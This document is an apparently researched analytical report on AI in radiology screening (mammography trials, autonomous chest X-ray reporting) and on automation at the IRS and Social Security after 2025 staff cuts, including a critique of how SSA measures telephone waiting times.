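|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | One | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | One | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 2,875 | Two | 208 | 72.3 |

Lång and colleagues let radiologists see the score as they read, expecting them to search high-risk scans more carefully and recall fewer healthy women whose scans were low-risk. But a reader may also trust a low score that is wrong.

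### What the trial showed about missed cancers

Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson published the full results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Of the 105,934 women randomised, they excluded 19. The main outcome was the number of *interval cancers*, which are breast cancers diagnosed after a clear screen and before the next one, or within two years of the last. Some are new tumours and others are tumours that the readers missed.

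ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reports 82 interval cancers in the AI group (1.55 per 1,000 women) and 93 in the double-reading group (1.76 per 1,000). Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

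MASAI was a *non-inferiority* trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance. The researchers were willing to accept up to 20% more interval cancers in exchange for less work. At the rate in the double-reading group, that is one extra interval cancer for about every 2,800 women. The interval cancer rate with AI-supported reading was 0.88 times the rate with double reading, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. Because the upper limit of 1.18 is below 1.20, the researchers could conclude that AI-supported reading is not worse by more than their margin.

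They could not conclude that it prevents interval cancers. The confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, so it includes no difference. If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this wide about 41% of the time. The press text that ecancer carried nevertheless announced a 12% reduction in later diagnoses. An expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, more accurately called the fall nonsignificant. By a rough calculation from the number of cases, a trial would need more than half a million women for a difference of this size to reach the usual threshold for significance.

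The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant but needs careful interpretation. Screening found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other, a difference of 76, while interval cancers differed by only 11. Randomised groups of this size should start with similar numbers of cancers, so most of the extra cancers found in the AI group had counterparts in the other group that were still undiagnosed two years later. Finding a slow-growing cancer early may save a life later, or it may lead to treatment for a tumour that would never have caused harm. Both kinds of detection raise the sensitivity figure. The expert panel thought a real benefit more likely, since most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Results from later screening rounds should help to settle the question.

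The evidence for replacing the second reader is still unusually good. Its main limits are that the MASAI trial took place in one country, used one AI system and one type of mammography machine, and involved 16 radiologists, nearly all of them experienced. A programme with mostly new readers would rely on single reading by radiologists of a kind the trial hardly tested.

### Why the saving stops at half

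In the 2023 analysis, radiologists made 44.3% fewer readings in the AI group than in the other group (46,345 compared with 83,231).

Suppose that a programme screens *N* women. Double reading takes 2*N* readings. If a share *s* of the scans still gets two readers and the rest get one, the number of readings is

(1 − *s*)*N* + 2*sN* = (1 + *s*)*N*

and the work falls by

(2*N* − (1 + *s*)*N*) / 2*N* = (1 − *s*)/2.

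A 44% cut in readings would imply that two radiologists read about 12% of scans in the AI group. They actually read only about 8%, which by itself would give a 46% cut. The reported cut is smaller because Lång and colleagues also counted readings at consensus meetings, which added about 3,200 to each group. The cut cannot exceed 50% while one person reads every scan, however good the software becomes, and MASAI was already close to that limit.

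The time saved is less dramatic than the percentage, because each mammogram takes little more than a minute to read. Breast radiologists also have to examine the women they recall. Lång and colleagues did not time the work, but they estimated that AI saved 4.6 months of one radiologist's time for the 40,000 women, assuming 50 scans an hour. With the same saving per woman, a programme that screens 100,000 women would free about one radiologist for a year.

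To save more work, a programme must leave some scans unread. If a share *u* of scans gets no reader and a share *s* gets two, the work falls by (1 + *u* − *s*)/2, which exceeds 50% only when *u* is larger than *s*. MASAI did not test this. Its first author, Jessie Gommers, said in ecancer's report that the study does not support replacing professionals, because at least one radiologist still reads each scan. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026), Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist in Barcelona, similarly described the scheme as a reorganisation of radiologists' work.

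The further step of having nobody read the 30,464 scans that scored 1 to 7 would have cut the work in the trial by about four fifths. Radiologists found six cancers among those scans, which at 50 scans an hour is one for every 100 hours of reading. Screening would have missed at least those six cancers, or 2.5% of the total, and might also have missed some women with symptoms. About a quarter of the recalls among scans scoring 1 to 9 followed a symptom the woman had reported, such as a lump, and a program that analyses only the image has no access to those reports.

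### Mammograms that nobody reads

Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* describes a Spanish study by Esperanza Elías-Cabot and colleagues of 31,301 women who had mammograms between 2022 and 2024. The study compared standard double reading with a scheme in which the AI system Transpara cleared low-risk scans without a radiologist reading them, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. The radiologists' reading workload fell by 63.6%. Cancers found rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women, and recalls rose from 4.8% to 5.5%. About seven more women were recalled for each extra cancer found.

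Higher detection does not establish that the unread scans were free of cancer, because the extra cancers must have come from the third of scans that radiologists read with AI help. To learn what the unread scans contained, researchers have to follow the women and count interval cancers, as MASAI did. Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting* reports that the Spanish researchers called for automated checks of image quality and continuous surveillance of the software before any programme adopts the scheme.

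European certification has moved faster than this evidence. In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara announced the first European certificate for software that reports a screening mammogram as normal with no radiologist reading it. The company's main study, PRAIM, covered 463,094 women at 12 German sites. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with Vara's software and 5.7 without it. But The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* points out that PRAIM tested AI as support for double reading. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* explains that German screening requires two independent radiologists. The radiologists also chose when to use the software, so the two groups of women may have differed from the start.

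Vara attributes the certificate largely to a monitoring system that tracks changes in equipment, cancer detection and recalls at each site, and returns the site to full human reading if the figures leave set limits. This is a sensible precaution, but it only works if enough radiologists are still available. A programme that had cut its reading by 63.6%, as in the Spanish study, would suddenly need almost three times as many reading hours. If it had adopted the software because it was short of radiologists, it would have no obvious way to staff those hours.

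### ChestLink and normal chest X-rays

Normally only one person reads a chest X-ray, so if software clears it, no human reads it at all. ChestLink, developed by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, has had European permission to clear X-rays this way since 2022. AuntMinnie's *Sectra completes acquisition of AI firm Oxipit* reports that the Swedish imaging company Sectra now owns Oxipit.

The software checks an adult's X-ray for 75 kinds of finding. If it is highly confident that the image shows nothing abnormal, it writes a normal report and signs it off. Every other X-ray goes to the radiologists in order of priority, with the suspected findings marked. Oxipit tuned the system to miss as few abnormalities as possible, so it also sends many normal X-rays to radiologists.

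Clinics are supposed to introduce the software gradually. According to *AI Enters the Radiology Department*, Oxipit first runs a clinic's own X-rays through it to see how many it can clear, then evaluates its performance there before letting it work alone. Sectra's *Oxipit CXR Autonomous AI* recommends full autonomy for sites that already use a semi-autonomous version. As in Utah, the supplier plays a large part in judging when the system is ready.

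Two published tests had rather different results. In *Using artificial intelligence to detect chest X-rays with no significant findings*, Keski-Filppula, Nikki and colleagues (2022) ran ChestLink on 9,579 old X-rays of primary care patients in Oulu, Finland. It cleared 1,701 of them and was wrong about nine, or one in every 189. It missed four slightly enlarged hearts, four slight opacities in the lungs and one small collection of fluid, none of which was an emergency.

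Plesner, Müller and colleagues, in *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, tested ChestLink on X-rays from 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals, including emergency patients and inpatients. Three chest radiologists decided what each image showed. ChestLink flagged 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays, a sensitivity of 99.1%. The ten it missed were among the 130 X-rays it cleared as normal, an error rate of one in 13, and one of the ten was critical. Sensitivity can be very high even when a fair number of the "normal" reports are wrong, because it compares the errors with all the abnormal X-rays, not with those the software cleared. According to Keen, in *Automation, not replacement*, the Stanford radiologist Nancy Pham has credited ChestLink with 99.9% precision in identifying normal X-rays. The corresponding figures are 99.5% in Oulu and 92% in Denmark.

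The error rates differ partly because more of the Danish patients had abnormal X-rays (72%, against about half in Oulu), which gave the software more chances to clear one wrongly. The definition of "normal" also differed, as the Danish researchers counted even minor changes as abnormal. In Oulu, the original radiologists had described something abnormal in 156 of the X-rays that ChestLink cleared, but two senior radiologists dismissed 147 of these findings as insignificant or over-diagnosed. Without that second opinion, the error rate would have been 9% instead of 0.5%. The dismissals may well have been right, since many concerned healed ribs and similar changes. Oxipit supplied the software that classified the original reports, and one of the Oulu study's authors worked for the company.

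In the Danish study, the hospitals' own radiology reports identified 93.5% of the critical X-rays, while ChestLink flagged all but one of the 617. This comparison favours the software because it flagged 91% of all the X-rays, and a reader who flags nearly every X-ray will miss very little. But it does show that radiologists also miss critical X-rays, so their reports are an imperfect standard for comparison.

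The savings are smaller than in breast screening. ChestLink cleared 18% of the X-rays in Oulu and 9% in Denmark, whereas MASAI cut reading by 44% while every scan was still read. When ChestLink won approval, Oxipit expected it to automate 15% to 40% of daily reporting (Fischer, 2022, *Oxipit scores CE Mark for first autonomous AI application, ChestLink*). The share of normal X-rays limits the savings. In a British evaluation of 82,761 reports, clinicians had judged 45% normal (AuntMinnie, *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting*). If ChestLink recognised about a third of the normal X-rays, as it did in Oulu, it would clear some 16% of the total.

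### Where software may report alone

A CE mark certifies that a device meets European requirements. ChestLink's mark covers 32 countries, and Vara holds one in the same risk class, but whether a programme may use such a product depends on national screening guidelines. The EU's AI Act will also require human oversight of AI in medical devices. The Next Web reports that the EU has deferred this duty until August 2028, so the first autonomous products will operate before it applies.

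British law still requires a person to sign the report. In *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) explain that medical radiation rules require a human operator, so software cannot legally report alone. Data protection law would also give patients a right to opt out. Nash and colleagues favour changing the radiation rules once the safety thresholds are clear, but they note that nobody has settled who would be accountable for an error.

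In 2018, the FDA authorised software that detects diabetic eye disease without a clinician interpreting the image. It was the only American product on Keen's July 2026 list of autonomous products in clinical use, which included no FDA-cleared product for radiology. The FDA's recent decisions concern tools that help radiologists. In September 2026 it cleared one that finds and marks suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026). It has also granted "breakthrough" status to two products that write reports. *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays* (Reuter, 2026) describes one that would prepare preliminary reports covering more than 100 findings, and *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) announced the other in November. Breakthrough status gives a company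 closer contact with the agency during review but does not permit sale.

### The New York proposal

Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's 11 public hospitals, wants American rules changed so that AI can read mammograms and X-rays first and radiologists check only the images it finds abnormal. At a forum on 25 March 2026, he said that hospitals could already replace "a great deal of radiologists" if they took on the regulatory challenge. He expected major savings and wider access to breast screening, according to Radiology Business' *CEO of America’s largest public hospital system says he’s ready to replace*. Sandra Scott, who heads a small Brooklyn hospital with tight margins, called the idea a game-changer.

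MASAI does not support this proposal, because American hospitals usually have only one radiologist read each mammogram, and removing that reader would leave any scan the software cleared unread. David Lubarsky, who leads another New York hospital group, offered more direct evidence. He said that when his hospitals' AI gives a negative result for a woman who is not at high risk, it is wrong about three times in 10,000. In MASAI, between 15 and 18 women in 10,000 developed an interval cancer within two years, even though radiologists had read every scan. Lubarsky's figure must therefore refer to women at much lower risk, a shorter follow-up or a narrower definition of error. It is closer to the two cancers per 10,000 that Swedish radiologists found among scans scoring 1 to 7.

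Radiologists objected strongly. Mohammed Suhail, a radiologist in San Diego, told Radiology Business that reading by AI alone "would immediately result in patient harm and death" and that hospitals would cut costs to the detriment of patients if the law let them. The Spanish results suggest that the prediction of immediate deaths is overstated for low-risk scans, but in that study two radiologists read every scan not classed as low-risk, and Katz described no such arrangement.

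Jack Brunner, who directs radiology for Los Angeles County's public health system, argued that replacing radiologists with software would save relatively little, AuntMinnie's *ARRS* reported from a radiology conference in April. Radiologists' pay is less than 1% of his system's annual budget of $9.2 billion. Even if software replaced all of them at no cost, the county would save under $92 million, against a projected deficit of $1.2 billion. He also thought the technology was not ready and expected lawyers and legislators to resist. The proportion may differ in New York. Saving $92 million would help a public service considerably, but it would not close the deficit.

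The argument from savings also fits poorly with the argument from shortage. A hospital that cannot fill a radiologist's post pays no salary for it, so using software there adds a cost, though it may also provide a service. Large savings come from replacing radiologists the hospital already employs, or the overtime and outside firms that cover for missing ones. Katz spoke mainly about cost, and his argument would apply just as well in a city with plenty of radiologists.

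### Is a chest X-ray a measurement or a judgement?

At a Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) debate in December 2025, Saurabh Jha of the University of Pennsylvania argued that AI should read chest X-rays on its own. Klenske, in the society's daily bulletin, summarised his view that chest X-rays have become so common that doctors now use them mainly to manage known illness, for example to check that a feeding tube is in place. Jha compared them to a white blood cell count, which a machine reports and no pathologist repeats. According to Carey, in *Is AI ready for autonomous reads of chest x-rays?*, he proposed that for portable X-rays the software report only the position of tubes and lines, whether the lungs look better or worse, and whether a lung has collapsed. He also questioned what purpose the AI would serve if a radiologist had to check every X-ray.

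Warren Gefter, a retired chest radiologist from the same university, replied that current systems are not accurate or comprehensive enough and lack the context needed for harder cases. He cited reports that described an artificial hip on a chest X-ray or compared an image with an earlier one that did not exist. He said that autonomous use would also need constant monitoring for *drift*, a loss of accuracy as patients or equipment change, and that no reliable methods for this existed. He preferred to have AI draft reports for radiologists to correct, partly because people and software make different mistakes and can catch each other's.

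Having AI draft reports may save less time than expected. Amy Hong, a Stanford radiologist who assessed the debate, described in RSNA's *AI and Chest X-Rays* a trial with nearly 12,000 X-rays in which AI cut reading time from about 189 seconds to 160. In another study, chest radiologists accepted 64% of the AI's reports unchanged, but she warned that correcting a poor draft can take as long as writing a report. When she compared four report-writing systems, the share of reports with invented content ranged from 5% to 55%. Hong expected developers to fix this very soon, and the figures may already be out of date. They are also of little use for judging ChestLink, which sorts X-rays and issues a report only when it finds no abnormality.

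Gefter accepted software for identifying normal X-rays, and Jha wanted radiologists to stay on for quality control, so the two speakers were closer than the format suggested. They differed on whether reading a chest X-ray is more like measuring something or more like judging it. A laboratory can test a cell counter on a sample with a known count, but there is no comparable standard for a normal chest X-ray, as the 147 dismissed findings in Oulu illustrate. The meaning of a normal result also depends on the patient. Nash and colleagues give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a more detailed scan even if the X-ray looks clear. Jha's comparison is persuasive for an X-ray taken to check a tube, but much weaker for that smoker's first X-ray.

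In an informal poll by the society's bulletin, 68.4% of respondents sided with Gefter. Most were presumably radiologists, who know the work well and have an interest in keeping it.

### How real is the shortage?

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that AI would soon replace radiologists, but the number of radiologists in the United States has grown since then. Semafor's *Hospitals consider replacing some radiologists with AI* (2026) attributes this growth to AI, saying it made radiologists more effective and so more in demand. This is possible. If AI cuts the time per X-ray from 189 seconds to 160, an 18% rise in the number of X-rays keeps radiologists' total hours the same, and any further rise creates more work than before. But Pham describes imaging volume outpacing the supply of radiologists, which an ageing population could cause even without AI.

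Hinton's failed prediction is weak evidence about what AI can do now, because American rules kept a radiologist in the process throughout and hospitals never had the chance to find out how many radiologists they could do without. The prediction is better evidence about planning, since hospitals would have a worse shortage of radiologists today if medical schools had trained fewer because of it.

Several signs suggest a real shortage, though none measures it well. Keen reports that the share of American radiologists who left their post or the profession each year rose from 5.3% in 2013 to 8.5% in 2022. Some moved to other hospitals, which suggests competition for staff but does not reduce the total number of radiologists. In Europe, about 19% of radiologists will retire within five years, but about 14% would do so in any profession with 35-year careers and an even spread of ages. In England,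 12% of posts in the mammography workforce were vacant in January 2023, according to The Engineer. Radiology Business describes American radiologists as increasingly costly as demand rises, which is consistent with a shortage in the economists' sense.

Britain has the most direct evidence of work going undone. Nash and colleagues put the shortfall of radiologists at 30%, expected to reach 40% by 2028, and say an estimated 330,000 X-rays have waited more than 30 days for a report. For those patients, the alternative to using software is a month's delay, which could matter a great deal to someone with an undiagnosed cancer. Still, software could move suspicious X-rays to the front of the queue while radiologists eventually read all of them. This would help the patients whom delay harms most, and British law already allows it. Clearing normal X-rays automatically would do more to shorten the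 queue.

Autonomous reading would also leave trainees with fewer normal X-rays to learn from, and Nash and colleagues note that some radiologists find recognising a normal image harder than spotting disease. Experienced readers who see only difficult cases may tire faster and begin to find abnormalities where there are none. Hospitals would lose a routine check too, because they cannot compare two radiologists' reports on an X-ray that no radiologist has read. Nash and colleagues suggest that trainees report some of the X-rays the software has cleared, and that radiologists reread a random selection. In Oulu, rereading 10% would have taken a tenth of the time saved and found, on average, about one of the nine errors.

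## US tax and benefits agencies: automation after staff cuts

In 2025, the Trump administration set out to shrink the US federal workforce and froze hiring. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which collects federal taxes, is short of staff partly because it offered many employees months of pay to leave. The Social Security Administration (SSA), which pays retirement and disability benefits, also lost thousands of staff that year. Officials at both agencies have looked to software to do part of the work.

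### Who left the IRS

The IRS lost 31,273 employees between January 2025 and January 2026, about 30% of its workforce, according to the *Snapshot Report* (2026) from its watchdog, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA). After new hires, the net loss was 28%. The IRS lost about 33% of its revenue agents, who audit the records of people and businesses, and 32% of its tax examiners, who process and check returns. The IT department lost 2,497 people, or 29%. A reorganisation moved another 1,143 to the chief operating officer's staff, so the department shrank by 42% in all.

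Taxpayer Services, the unit that answers taxpayers' questions, lost 11,330 people. In February 2026 the IRS moved 1,173 employees there from other units, whether or not they wanted to go, mostly to do work it normally gives junior staff. More than half of those moved held senior or specialist grades, so the IRS was easing the shortage in Taxpayer Services by taking expertise from other units.

FedScoop reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers in May 2025 that an "AI boom" would make up for at least some of the staff losses.

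### A shortage the employer chose

The IRS hardly has a shortage in the economists' sense, because an employer under a hiring freeze is not looking for more workers at current pay. Arrow and Capron would have called its situation a shortage of demand. It does have a shortage in the planners' sense, since it has fewer people than its work seems to need. TIGTA found that the backlogs of amended returns and letters had grown significantly. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found no plan to reduce the backlog of letters (*2025 Tax Filing*, 2026). The backlog predates the cuts, but the premise that worthwhile work is going undone looks sound.

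The premise that no other remedy will come in time is much weaker, and its strength depends on who makes the argument. An IRS manager who may hire at most one person for every four who leave can truthfully say that nobody else is coming, but the administration made that rule and could change it. Undoing the cuts would still be harder than making them. The IRS invited back 1,262 people who had accepted deferred resignation, and only 422 had returned by January 2026.

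The cuts also changed the baseline for judging an agent. Suppose an office answered 100 letters a day, lost staff and now answers 70, and an agent could answer another 20. Taxpayers would be better off with the agent than without it, but worse off than before the cuts. The right baseline is 70 for a manager deciding today whether to use the agent, but 100 for anyone judging the decision to cut staff and automate. An employer that uses 70 for both purposes can make the service worse and then present almost any software as an improvement.

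A government can also defend the cuts with an argument about cost, like Katz's for New York's hospitals, without mentioning a shortage. Voters may want a cheaper tax agency, and Congress has taken back or blocked about two thirds of the $79.4 billion it gave the IRS in 2022. Unanswered letters don't support this argument, which needs evidence that the software does the work acceptably for less money.

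### Agents that summarise cases

The IRS began to deploy AI agents in November 2025. Axios' *IRS deploys AI agents* reports that the software company Salesforce supplies the product, Agentforce, to three offices: the Office of Chief Counsel, where the agency's lawyers work; the Taxpayer Advocate Service, which helps people who cannot resolve a problem with the IRS; and the Office of Appeals, which hears disputes. The agents search and summarise case files so that staff can finish cases sooner. Paul Tatum, a Salesforce executive, said the agents may not make final decisions or pay out money.

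By that description, the agents augment the staff. They also have little to do with the largest staffing gap, because more than a third of the departures were from Taxpayer Services, which is not one of the three offices. Rob Fitzpatrick, a lawyer in the Office of Chief Counsel, gave Axios a different reason for using the agents: he wanted to compete with private law firms. He said "it would be negligence" not to start now, and thought the layoffs probably had other causes.

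Tatum's assurance covers only the last step of a case. An appeals officer who reads a summary instead of the full file still makes the decision, but may miss something the software left out, such as a letter that supports the taxpayer. The physicians who reviewed Doctronic's renewals faced the same risk.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies two older IRS fraud tools that make decisions without human review. One decides whether to grant relief to taxpayers whose accounts the IRS had flagged for possible identity theft. The other pauses a refund when a return suggests identity theft, and an employee later decides whether to release it. A pause is easy to reverse, but an honest taxpayer has to wait until an employee is free to do so.

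### Fewer people to build, buy and check the software

GAO began auditing the IRS's use of AI in April 2024, before the staff cuts, and finished in March 2026. The number of active AI uses on the IRS's internal list rose from 10 in August 2022 to 126 in June 2025, partly because record-keeping improved. Of the 126, 77 were still in development.

The cuts removed many of the IRS employees who build AI systems. The research and analytics unit lost 63 employees who worked on AI at least part of the time, about a tenth of its staff. Another team, under the chief technology officer, lost half its people and two staffing contracts, and paused or suspended support for 10 of its 11 AI projects. By February 2026 the IRS had disbanded that team and spread its resources across the IT department. A GAO official said that departing senior IT staff were hard to replace and that junior staff took over their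 tasks, according to Bloomberg Government's *GAO Finds IRS Could Improve Staffing, ERC Administration*.

An agency with few people to build software can buy it instead, and the Treasury's chief information officer told GAO that he wanted the IRS to use more ready-made commercial products. But buying also takes staff, and the procurement office lost over 40% of its people in May and June 2025. About 80% of the IRS's AI uses involved a contractor, and officials expected delays in signing and renewing contracts. The IRS also cancelled the contract for one translation tool without consulting the officials responsible for it.

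The team that oversees AI across the IRS lost more than three quarters of its capacity, counting both employees and contractors. It stopped checking the quality of entries in the agency's list of AI uses and began accepting entries with little more than a name, a contact and a business unit. GAO found at least one fault in 62 entries, and more than a quarter stated no expected benefit. The list also omitted several tools that investigators use to build criminal cases and, at first, the AI that a contractor, ID.me, uses to verify taxpayers' identities. IRS officials had not known that ID.me was using AI.

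Some weaknesses in the IRS's oversight of AI had causes other than staff cuts. In March 2025 the agency suspended central reviews of new AI systems because federal guidance had changed, and in February 2026 it restored them for "high-impact" uses, which can significantly affect people's rights or safety. Even before the cuts, the IRS had no body responsible for AI investment across the agency, and five business units had acquired six separate tools for reading paper tax forms.

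The loss of ordinary tax staff also affected the IRS's AI. The agency may never deploy one system for choosing which returns to audit, because it may not have enough auditors to act on the choices. Developers also need completed audits from revenue agents, whose work the software might reduce, to train such a system and check whether it chose well. Fewer audits give them less data, and one team told GAO in May 2025 that it could not validate a new system because too few staff were available to collect the audit information.

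GAO made eight recommendations. It asked the IRS to plan for the AI skills it needs, check the entries in its list of AI uses, improve the guidance for writing them, tell staff more clearly what the list should include, find existing contracts that involve AI, coordinate between business units, link each use to the agency's goals, and measure results. The IRS agreed with all eight. Its chief executive, Frank Bisignano, replied that its uses of AI were "growing rapidly", according to Accounting Today's *IRS AI projects fall by the wayside due to staff cuts*. The IRS may find the recommendations hard to carry out, because the oversight team said the hiring freeze meant it had to train existing staff when it would have preferred to hire.

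The recommendation to measure results is the most relevant to Bessent's claim. The IRS collected figures on the technical performance of its AI but had no common measure of results such as staff hours saved. Without one, nobody can tell how much of the lost labour the "AI boom" has replaced.

GAO's evidence comes largely from interviews with officials, and much of it concerns what could go wrong. The 2025 filing season went about as well as earlier ones, and the IRS processed paper returns in 16 days, four days faster than in 2024. This is weak evidence about the effect of the cuts, because the IRS had required filing-season staff who accepted the resignation offer to stay until the season ended. In December 2025 an internal IRS report warned that units would enter the next season undertrained or understaffed.

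### Ten times as many automated calls?

The IRS's voice bots and chatbots had over 5 million sessions in the 2024 filing season and nearly 25 million in 2025. These counts do not show how many taxpayers got the answer they needed. Social Security's telephone figures have the same limitation, and an inspector general has examined them.

SSA's national telephone line can answer 74 common questions by automated conversation and take simple requests, such as one for a replacement Medicare card. According to SSA OIG's *Social Security Administration’s Telephone Metrics* (2025), an audit by the agency's Office of the Inspector General, automation handled about 300,000 calls a month in the 2024 fiscal year and almost 2.9 million a month in 2025. (The US government's fiscal year begins in October of the previous calendar year.)

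The true increase was probably much smaller. Until April 2025, SSA counted automated responses instead of calls, so it counted a caller twice if they asked about a replacement card and then about an office's location. The inspector general also did not check the 2024 figures, which came from an older telephone system. SSA later published its own comparison of October through April in three fiscal years.

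| Callers served, October to April (millions) | 2023–24 | 2024–25 | 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| National line, by software | 6.7 | 24.7 | 13.2 |
| National line, by staff | 16.3 | 17.5 | 22.9 |
| Field offices, by software | none listed | 1.4 | 5.7 |
| Field offices, by staff | 14.7 | 15.3 | 11.8 |

The first figure equals nearly a million automated calls a month in 2023–24, more than three times the number in the audit. According to SSA's later figures, automated calls on the national line roughly doubled in two years. The 2024–25 count includes the period of double counting and a surge of calls about a new law that affected over 3.2 million beneficiaries. After SSA corrected its counting method, software handled about 2 million calls a month for the rest of fiscal year 2025.

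Staff served 5.4 million more callers on the national line in 2025–26 than a year earlier, an increase of 31%. But field office staff answered 3.6 million fewer, offsetting about two thirds of that gain. The shift from staff to software is clearest in the field offices, where the number of callers served by software rose from 1.4 million to 5.7 million.

### How an accurate average left out most of the waiting

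SSA's main measure of telephone service is the *average speed of answer*, which it defines as the average time callers actively wait on hold before speaking to an employee. When the expected wait exceeds five minutes, the system offers to call the caller back. Someone who accepts the first offer is counted as having waited zero minutes, however long the callback takes.

If *H* callers hold for an average of *w* minutes and *C* callers accept a callback at once, the average speed of answer is

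*Hw* / (*H* + *C*).

In the 2025 fiscal year, Social Security staff answered 9.3 million callers who stayed on the line and called back 23.8 million. Nextgov's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* (2025) gives the average hold as 59 minutes. Counting callbacks as zero wait brings the average down to about 17 minutes, close to the 15 minutes that the inspector general reported for the year. Callbacks took 109 minutes on average. Including those waits, the average caller who reached an employee waited about 95 minutes.

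Under this formula, the average can also improve when nobody gets help sooner. Suppose that 100 people call and each waits an hour for help. If all of them hold, the average is 60 minutes. If 70 accept a callback, it falls to 18 minutes, although everyone still waits an hour. Time on hold is still worth measuring, because people who accept a callback can do something else while they wait.

About 25 million calls to SSA ended without any service, and none of the published waiting times include them. Some callers got a message that the lines were full. Others hung up, after an average of 22 to 38 minutes depending on the month, or missed three attempts to call them back. SSA also cancelled callbacks that staff had not made by the end of the day, so those callers did not lengthen the average callback wait. Out of every 100 calls, software handled about 37, staff took about 10 after a hold and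 25 by calling back, and about 28 got no service. Some of the callers who got no service probably tried again, so the 25 million calls probably came from fewer than 25 million people.

The inspector general nevertheless found the published figures accurate. The auditors recalculated them from SSA's raw data, using SSA's definitions, and got the same results. This kind of audit can show that an agency calculated its chosen measure correctly without showing that the measure is a good one. The auditors did explain how the zeros reduce the average, and they reported the longer waits next to it.

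Both sides said the audit supported them. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who had asked for it, told Nextgov that Bisignano, who runs both SSA and the IRS, "lied about call wait times". SSA (2025) announced that the audit had confirmed its figures and that the "average wait time" had fallen from 30 minutes to 7. Bisignano had also used "wait time" and "average speed of answer" as if they meant the same thing. SSA calculated the figure correctly, but calling it a wait time was misleading. In September 2025, when the published figure was 7 minutes, callers who stayed on hold waited 19 minutes on average and those who chose a callback waited just over an hour.

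SSA tracked the longer waits internally. It had published both figures in March 2025, but by the end of July it had removed most of its telephone measures from its website. Bisignano told lawmakers that SSA made the change to avoid discouraging people from calling.

The measures for automated calls are weaker still. SSA offers its post-call survey only to people who spoke to an employee, so the 87% of respondents who said their problem was solved at the first contact do not include anyone who dealt only with the software. SSA does review transcripts of automated calls and collects comments through its website. But it counts callers as served if the software gave a response or completed a task, so someone who got an unhelpful answer and hung up would apparently count. SSA's *Annual Performance Report FYs 2025–2027* sets a goal of serving more callers through self-service. An agency using such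 a count could meet this goal by making employees harder to reach. It could guard against that by checking how many callers ring again about the same problem within a week or two, or visit an office.

### Did the service get better?

The government has good grounds for saying that SSA's telephone line improved during 2025. Every measure was better in September than in January, including those SSA had stopped publishing.

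| National line | January 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Average speed of answer | 30 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Average wait for callers who held | 1 hour 40 minutes | 19 minutes |
| Average wait for a callback | 2 hours 32 minutes | 1 hour 2 minutes |
| Calls abandoned in the queue | 3.4 million | 0.9 million |

January was the worst month for the first three measures, so comparing September with January exaggerates the improvement in them. But the September waits were also well below those of October 2024.

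It is less clear how much of this was due to automation. The average speed of answer fell from 30 minutes in January to 12 in May while the number of employees on the line fell by 9%, which fits SSA's view that its new telephone system helped, but the surge in calls was also ending by then. In July SSA assigned about 1,000 field office employees a day to the telephones, a quarter more people than in June, and the average fell from 13.3 minutes to 7.5 in a month. The extra people are the most obvious explanation for that last improvement.

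The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a research organisation that opposes the cuts, argues in *Trump Administration Personnel Policies Harming Social Security Customer Service, Risk Lasting Damage* that SSA improved its telephone service at the expense of other work. SSA lost about 7,500 employees in the year to January 2026, or 13%, and hired fewer than 100 people in 2025. Field office employees do none of their usual work on days when they answer the national line. SSA later moved claims-processing staff to the telephones too, many with only a few hours of training. A new claims representative normally needs about two years to learn the job, so SSA will have few experienced people to replace those who leave next.

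According to SSA, two of its backlogs shrank in the year to April 2026, which answers part of this criticism. First-time disability claims awaiting a decision fell from about 1 million to 853,000, and pending items at its processing centres fell from 6.2 million to 4.9 million. These figures exclude people waiting for a hearing after SSA refused them disability benefits. CBPP found that their number rose from about 271,000 in January 2025 to nearly 344,000 in February 2026, while the number of judges who hear the cases fell by 13%. An Urban Institute analysis cited by CBPP suggested that fewer new claims and a higher refusal rate could explain the smaller backlog of first-time claims. More refusals would also lead to more appeals, which would move part of the backlog to hearings.

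The inspector general did not examine how field offices coped without the staff who were answering telephones. SSA managers told the auditors that they had seen no major problems. In June 2026 the official leading the inspector general's office listed recent audits of SSA's service (Anderson, 2026, *Written Testimony*). Those audits covered staffing and workloads in local offices, but the December 2025 audit was still the only one on telephone waiting times. The argument continued in Congress in July, when Democratic senators demanded answers about office closures (Wagner, 2026, *Dem senators demand answers on SSA field office closures despite Bisignano’s vow*).

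SSA reports that the average wait at a field office fell from 23.4 minutes to 20.8 in the year to April 2026, and that people with appointments waited about six minutes. These figures are encouraging, but they have the same weakness as the telephone average, in that they cover only the wait on the day of the visit. CBPP reports that in August 2025 more than half of people applying for retirement or survivors' benefits had waited over a month for their appointment.

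## Software: more code and more security flaws than people can review

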